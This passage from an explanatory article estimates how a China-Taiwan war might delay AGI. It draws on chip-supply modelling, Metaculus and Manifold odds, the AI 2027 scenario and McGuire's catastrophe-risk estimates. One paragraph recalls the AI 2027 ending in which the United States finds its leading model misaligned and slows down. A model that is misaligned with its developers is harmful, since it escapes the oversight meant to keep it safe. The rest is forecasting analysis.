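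One can use the same code to estimate the delay by comparing OpenBrain's progress with and without the invasion. The table does this for the pro-compute version, assuming a November 2026 invasion, an 18-fold cut and pooling. The last column keeps these assumptions but holds new supply at its reduced level.

| OpenBrain's total operations since May 2025 | No invasion or pooling | Invasion, as in the post's code | Invasion, supply stays low |
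| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 10^29 | 28 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| 3 × 10^29 | 39 months | 41 months | 43 months |
| 1 × 10^30 | 51 months | 64 months | 97 months |

Pooling at first puts OpenBrain ahead of its peacetime schedule, but it reaches 3 × 10^29 operations two months late. It reaches the largest total about 13 months late in the post's version, or almost four years late if supply stays low.

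The gap arises because the code makes the reduced supply grow about 3.4-fold a year from the month of the invasion, which erases an 18-fold cut in about 2.4 years. The post doesn't explain where those chips would come from. A first large fab on a new site would take about four years, so the recovery looks much too fast. The code also leaves DeepCent's supply uncut, even though the post says both countries would lose Taiwan's chips. That makes the ties come too early but doesn't affect the delays in the table.

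### Could a war speed AI up?

Governments at war spend heavily on research, which could in principle outweigh the loss of chips. In December 2025, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, gave an 18% chance that it would. The market used play money and had very little trading, so the figure amounts to the opinion of a few people.

The market's creator plans to judge the answer by the forecast of AGI's date on another site, Metaculus, and to cancel all bets if no war happens. An 18% price therefore means that traders expected a war to make forecasters push their dates back, but it doesn't show how far. One commenter on the market thought a war would probably be too short for military research to make up for the disruption to chips. Another pointed out that nobody could know what would have happened without the war.

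*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a scenario in which leaders realize the importance of AGI during a war and start secret national projects. They might also attack each other's fabs and data centers, and according to the post, enough sabotage could delay AGI significantly. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* expected the collapse of trade between China and the United States to cause delays on both sides, with longer delays if they attacked each other's power grids, which could leave installed chips without electricity.

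In the first years of a war, a government could pay for researchers and new fabs, but it couldn't buy chips that nobody was making, so the quickest way to give a project more compute would be to take chips from other users. In the worked example with algorithms improving at full speed, the leading project would need 3.2 times its own compute to reach the tenfold goal on time. Merging the five largest Western developers might provide just enough. The thousandfold goal would take 32 times its compute, and at the end of 2025 the whole world had only seven to ten times as much AI compute as OpenAI.

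## What AI forecasts leave out about a Taiwan war

A war over Taiwan can only delay AGI if it starts before AGI arrives. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that this could easily happen, though it does not predict a war, and that AI forecasters have mostly ignored the possibility. It says their scenarios either contain no war or contain one that starts because of AI.

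In *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States is ahead in compute. In another scenario the author cites, China blockades the island as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI development. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also publishes forecasts meant to take everything into account, but the author notes that they never mention a conflict.

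### A war about something else

The argument assumes that China has reasons to attack Taiwan unrelated to AI. China is building landing barges, practicing landings with civilian ferries, and holding exercises around Taiwan that could quickly turn into a blockade. Its military reportedly aims to be ready for a war over the island by 2027. Xi Jinping is in his seventies and may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. He may also think China's chances will get worse as its growth slows and its population ages.

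These are better signs of what China could do than of what it intends. The Estonian defense institute ICDS (2026) judged an attack unlikely while purges had left only two men running China's top military commission, both with other demanding jobs. But it also raised the more worrying possibility that Xi removed his top general for calling an immediate attack infeasible. Improve the News' *Will there be a cross-strait Taiwan military crisis* (2026) quotes an April 2026 assessment that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification.

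When the post was written, Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance of one before 2030. The author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet accordingly.

The last premise is that AGI is far enough away for a war to come first. The author says it was reasonable to neglect a war unrelated to AI when many people expected AI to take off in 2027. But the author originally wrote that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected takeoff in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, replied that he was "saddened" by this reading of their new model and found it misleading. He linked to a graph of how his and his colleague Eli Lifland's forecasts had changed over time.

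The author apologized and said the claim came from running the model with Lifland's median settings. In that run, AI can automate coding in 2031 and becomes superintelligent in 2034. The corrected sentence says only that some of the forecasters' median dates for superintelligence are in the 2030s. A new footnote adds that their models still give a substantial chance of superintelligence before 2030, and that anyone confident of such an early date should put less weight on the post.

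Another commenter doubted that the mistake mattered. As the commenter read the forecasts, Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave at most a 27% chance of automated coding by January 2028, so a war in early 2027 would probably still come first. That seems right, but whether a war comes first also depends on the milestone. If automated coding arrives in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034, there are three more years in which a war could start before superintelligence.

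The author accepts that a model of AI progress can reasonably leave out wars, but thinks forecasters should say when they have done this and ideally give the odds of a war alongside the forecast. An earlier short LessWrong post made a similar point about models based on compute, including Epoch AI's. Its author thought most of these models ignored a possible Taiwan crisis, wasn't sure they should include one, and advised readers to keep the omission in mind.

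At least one AI forecast does consider a conflict over Taiwan. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters that included Lifland, said in a footnote to its AGI forecast that the result depended significantly on whether China blockaded or invaded Taiwan. The group thought AGI was roughly 20% more likely if China did neither, though it called this highly uncertain. The implied effect of a conflict could be much larger than 20%. If the chance of conflict was one in three, for example, a conflict would have to halve the probability of AGI to make the peaceful forecast 20% higher than the overall one.

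### War as one of ten steps

The 2023 contest essay also includes the risk of war in its forecast. It lists ten conditions that must be met for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, estimates the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplies them to get 0.4%. It puts the chance of avoiding "derailment from wars" at 70%, and the chance that a severe war would delay AGI past 2043 at 75%. Together, these estimates imply about a 40% chance of a severe war.

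Removing the risk of war raises the essay's final probability only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. The essay's estimate of a 16% chance that AGI becomes cheap enough to run lowers the final probability much more.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected on the EA Forum that avoiding war is not a necessary step, because AGI could arrive by 2043 even if there was a war. He read the 70% as an adjustment for the risk of war. On that reading, war is just one reason to expect AGI later, and the essay should also have listed reasons to expect it sooner.

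One of the essay's writers replied that a war would not make AGI impossible by 2043, and that the writers had said so in the essay. He thought it was easier to forecast such factors separately than to combine them implicitly in fewer estimates.

The multiplication is sound if the 70% means the share of otherwise successful futures in which AGI still arrives on time. Christiano's point about one-sidedness is harder to answer. Another commenter suggested adding the chance that an extreme event would bring about AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise have arrived later. The writer agreed that this would produce much higher numbers. A third commenter, asked how often an invasion of Taiwan might have that effect, guessed 20%, or more if the war started by about 2030 and nearly zero if it started in 2041.

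The 70% may also be too low because an earlier step in the essay assumes that the world builds far more chip factories. A commenter pointed out that Taiwan would then probably matter less, and the writer conceded that the estimate might give too much weight to where factories are today.

### What the forecasting questions count

Most of the odds in these discussions come from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probabilities. The main question is *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), where each year means a deadline of January 1. The Metaculus forecast for an invasion before 2035 rose from 35% in February 2025 to 41% in July.

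The matching question on blockades is Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023). Its odds rose quickly from their December 2024 level, but only 90 people had answered by November 2025, compared with 886 for the invasion question.

| Metaculus question | Deadline | Earlier odds | Later odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-scale invasion | Before 2028 | 20% (July 2025) | 10% (November 2025) |
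| Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 25% (February 2025) | 30% (July 2025) |
| Full-scale invasion | Before 2035 | 35% (February 2025) | 41% (July 2025) |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 30% (December 2024) | 40% (November 2025) |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 50% (December 2024) | 70% (November 2025) |

The 10% estimate and Manifold's 22% are both for an invasion before 2028, so readers of the LessWrong post saw the higher of two very different estimates. The two sites' estimates for 2030 were closer, with Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* at about a third in spring 2026.

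That market follows Metaculus's definition of an invasion, which requires at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel on Taiwan, sent to put the main island under Beijing's rule. A blockade doesn't count, and neither does a missile attack that destroys every fab without a landing. Another Manifold market, on an invasion before 2027, explicitly excludes blockades. Using invasion odds as the odds of a Taiwan disruption therefore leaves out a blockade, which Metaculus users consider more likely than an invasion.

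Adding the two sets of odds would be wrong too, because a blockade could turn into an invasion. With a 40% chance of a blockade before 2030 and a 30% chance of an invasion, the chance of at least one is between 40% and 70%.

Forecasters disagree about blockades more than the single Metaculus figure suggests. *Formosa*, a June 2025 EA Forum post by McGuire and Ottinger, is mainly about invasion. McGuire, who did the analysis, said in the comments that he thought a blockade was less likely than Metaculus users did. He said starving Taiwan into surrender might take six months to two years, during which other countries could come to its support, and he expected Beijing to prefer a quick takeover. Another commenter thought a cautious blockade was China's most likely move, because it would leave the United States to fire first.

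A blockade also might not stop chip exports. Manifold's *China blockades Taiwan in 2025* would have counted any confirmed case of Chinese forces physically keeping ships out of one of the main ports as a blockade, even if the attempt failed. Chips mostly leave Taiwan by air, so such a blockade could have happened without much effect on AI developers.

The Metaculus question *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* applies only if China launches a full-scale invasion, so its forecasts don't show how the US would respond to a blockade. Metaculus put the chance of a US military response at 65% in October 2024, and McGuire cited 62% in 2025. His own estimate was 50%, because he thought the Trump administration was less willing to defend other countries.

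Only one of these questions is directly about chip production. It is part of Metaculus' *The Taiwan Tinderbox* (2024), a series on US-China tensions, nuclear risk and the supply of AI chips. Forecasters estimate whether TSMC will lose large numbers of wafers in a short time before mid-2027 because of attack or sabotage at its Taiwanese fabs. Around autumn 2024, Metaculus gave a 28% chance of losing 10,000 wafers in a month, 16% for 30,000 in a month, and 14% for 300,000 in a year.

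These are small losses for TSMC. It makes at least 250,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan, so 10,000 is at most 4% of one month's advanced output, and 300,000 is about 2% of everything the company made in 2025. The question could resolve yes without AI developers noticing. It also wouldn't count a blockade that stopped exports but didn't affect the fabs. In June 2026, a related Metaculus forecast with only 12 participants gave a 10% chance of wafer losses if China launched a cyberattack on Taiwan's power grid by 2030, and 1.1% if it didn't.

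### No forecast of AGI after a war

Metaculus does not appear to have a question about when AGI would arrive if there were a war over Taiwan. The site does host other conditional questions, like the one about the power grid, so somebody could create one.

A war does appear among the "key factors" that users attach to the site's AGI questions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) lists a Chinese war with Taiwan, with 27 votes. A similar entry on the question about a more demanding kind of general AI had 83 votes in February 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Both entries are labeled "Earlier", as if a war would speed AI up. The labels are probably reversed, because the same list marks AI companies losing their funding as "Earlier" and more reliable AI agents as "later".

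Metaculus's AGI dates are supposed to allow for everything that might happen, including a war, so the complaint that forecasts leave out war applies less to them than to scenarios and compute models. But nobody can tell from a single date how much the risk of a Taiwan war changed it.

Manifold's markets come closer to a conditional forecast. One is on whether a war would speed AI up. In another, *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030, what will FLOP/s per dollar*, traders estimated how much computing power a dollar spent on top AI chips would buy ten years after an invasion, compared with just before it. They gave a 19% chance that it would buy less, and the middle estimate was that it would buy a little under four times as much. The market had hardly any trading, and it measures computing power per dollar, not how many chips developers could get.

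*Long list of AI questions*, on the EA Forum, proposes a better version, asking how much less computing power a dollar would buy one, two, five and ten years after an invasion than it would have without one. A forecaster would still have to work out what the loss meant for AGI.

### From the odds to an average delay

A forecaster who wants to include a war needs its probability, its timing relative to AGI, and the length of the delay it would cause:

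average delay = chance that war comes before AGI × delay if it does

If an invasion has a 4% chance of starting in any given year, it has about a one-in-three chance of starting within ten years, which is between McGuire's 25% and Metaculus's 41%. Two Metaculus forecasts can serve as dates for AGI without a war. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was September 2027. In March 2026, its forecast for the more demanding kind was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. Counting from December 2026, the chance that war comes first is about 3% for the earlier date and 21% for the later one.

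| Delay if war comes first | AGI otherwise due September 2027 | AGI otherwise due September 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 3 years | 1.1 months | 7.5 months |
| 10 years | 3.6 months | 25 months |

The same three-year setback delays the average arrival date for AGI by about one month or by more than seven, depending only on when AGI was otherwise expected. Forecasters who expect AGI in the 2030s therefore need to account for Taiwan, while those who expect it next year can nearly ignore it, even if they think losing Taiwan would be a disaster for chipmaking.

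The averages also combine very different outcomes. In the 2032 case, there is a 79% chance of no delay and a 21% chance of the full three years. The calculation probably overstates the delay from wars that start just before AGI is due, since developers would already have most of the chips they needed. It also understates the expected delay by leaving out blockades.

### Would a delay make the world safer?

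McGuire estimated that an invasion would add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. He has a strong record in forecasting competitions but claimed no expertise on Taiwan, and spent about 40 hours on the analysis.

Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 points. McGuire multiplied a 37% chance of invasion by a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance, his own guess, that the fighting turns nuclear. He expected mutual deterrence to hold in most cases but worried about accidents, such as an American strike on conventional missiles that also destroys nuclear ones.

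The other 0.6 points come from AI and biological risks, which he put at 10% in total, with AI accounting for 7 percentage points. He assumed that the world could prevent 40% of this risk, that three-quarters of the preventable part required international coordination, and that 65% of that depended on the United States and China working together. About two percentage points of risk therefore depend on their cooperation. He then assumed that an invasion would destroy a third of that cooperation, which gives 0.64 points, though he called these numbers made up.

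The nuclear figure includes the chance that China never invades, while the figure for AI and biology is conditional on an invasion. When both are calculated the same way, McGuire's inputs give an added risk of about 1.2 points today, or 3.1 points if China invades.

Several commenters thought McGuire had missed the most important consequence of an invasion, its effect on chips and AI. One argued that AI is the main source of catastrophic risk, so a large change in the chip supply would matter more than anything in his estimate. This commenter also doubted that an invasion would necessarily make an agreement on AI less likely. Another thought the effect on chips and AI timelines probably outweighed everything else, but couldn't say whether it was good or bad. McGuire had described advanced chipmaking, which Taiwan dominates, as arguably the key bottleneck for training better AI, but he discussed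 an invasion's effect on it only in a footnote. He suggested there that a hard-fought invasion might set China's chipmaking back a decade and give the West time to develop AGI safely, though he called this a strange thing to hope for.

The commenter who had guessed at a delay of a couple of years wrote that it would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but that a larger Chinese share of advanced chips afterwards would make the race closer and more dangerous. He put only question marks for the net effect.

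A Taiwan war could plausibly change the risk from AI by a tenth in either direction, which would be enough to alter McGuire's result. He puts that risk at 7%. If extra time cut it by a tenth, the 0.7-point reduction would cancel the 0.64 points added by lost cooperation. If a closer race raised it by a tenth, the harm would roughly double.

Extra time is only useful if people use it to work on safety. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts little room for safety research if governments come to see AI as a weapon during the war. A commenter on the post added that a war could rule out the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. In that ending, the United States discovers that its leading model is misaligned and gives the model's developer the chips of rival US companies, so that it can slow down without losing to China. If the government had already pooled those chips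 for the war, it could not do this, and the delay would have used up the lead it needed to slow down.

### Which country would lose more compute?

Whether the race would become closer depends on how much the United States and China each rely on Taiwan. The United States seems likely to lose more, since its AI companies buy most of their chips from TSMC. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggested that China could end up with about as much compute as the United States just by cutting off the American supply. Some LessWrong writers have argued that China should attack soon. One reasoned that every year of waiting would give American AI labs another $500 billion worth of equipment.

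But China needs Taiwan's chips too. A reply to that writer pointed out that the United States had just started selling Nvidia's H200, which TSMC makes, to China, and that an invasion would probably cut China off from its main source of compute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also predicted that Washington would stop chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have Intel and TSMC's Arizona fabs.

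China's advantage is that its own fabs would probably keep working. The author thought it would be hard to shut them down without bombing them, which the United States might avoid if the war was not mainly about AI. The fabs' technology may also improve. Around autumn 2024, Metaculus users gave an 81% chance that a Chinese fab would reach volume production at 3 nm or better before 2030, though that is weak evidence of how many AI chips it could make.

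The United States would start well ahead because of its installed compute. Forum writers cite figures from *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain has about nine times as much compute as DeepCent in May 2025. Even if OpenBrain got no new chips, DeepCent would have to add almost eight times its stock to catch up. Chinese fabs could not make that many chips quickly, so the United States would probably keep its lead for the first years of a war. After that, the lead would depend on which country expanded production faster, which the post's author wanted someone to model.

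The author thought that if each side disabled the other's fabs, the larger American stock of chips might be decisive. McGuire thought China might capture TSMC mostly intact if an invasion met little resistance, which could give China the advantage instead. The LessWrong author was more doubtful that China could use what it captured, because much of TSMC's skill lies with engineers who might refuse to cooperate.

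China might gain more from a blockade that never became a war. The fabs would be undamaged, so China could bargain over access to them, and the United States might agree to loosen its export controls or even share TSMC's or ASML's technology. The author worried that American leaders who didn't take AGI seriously would see this as a minor concession, or even as a new market for American companies.
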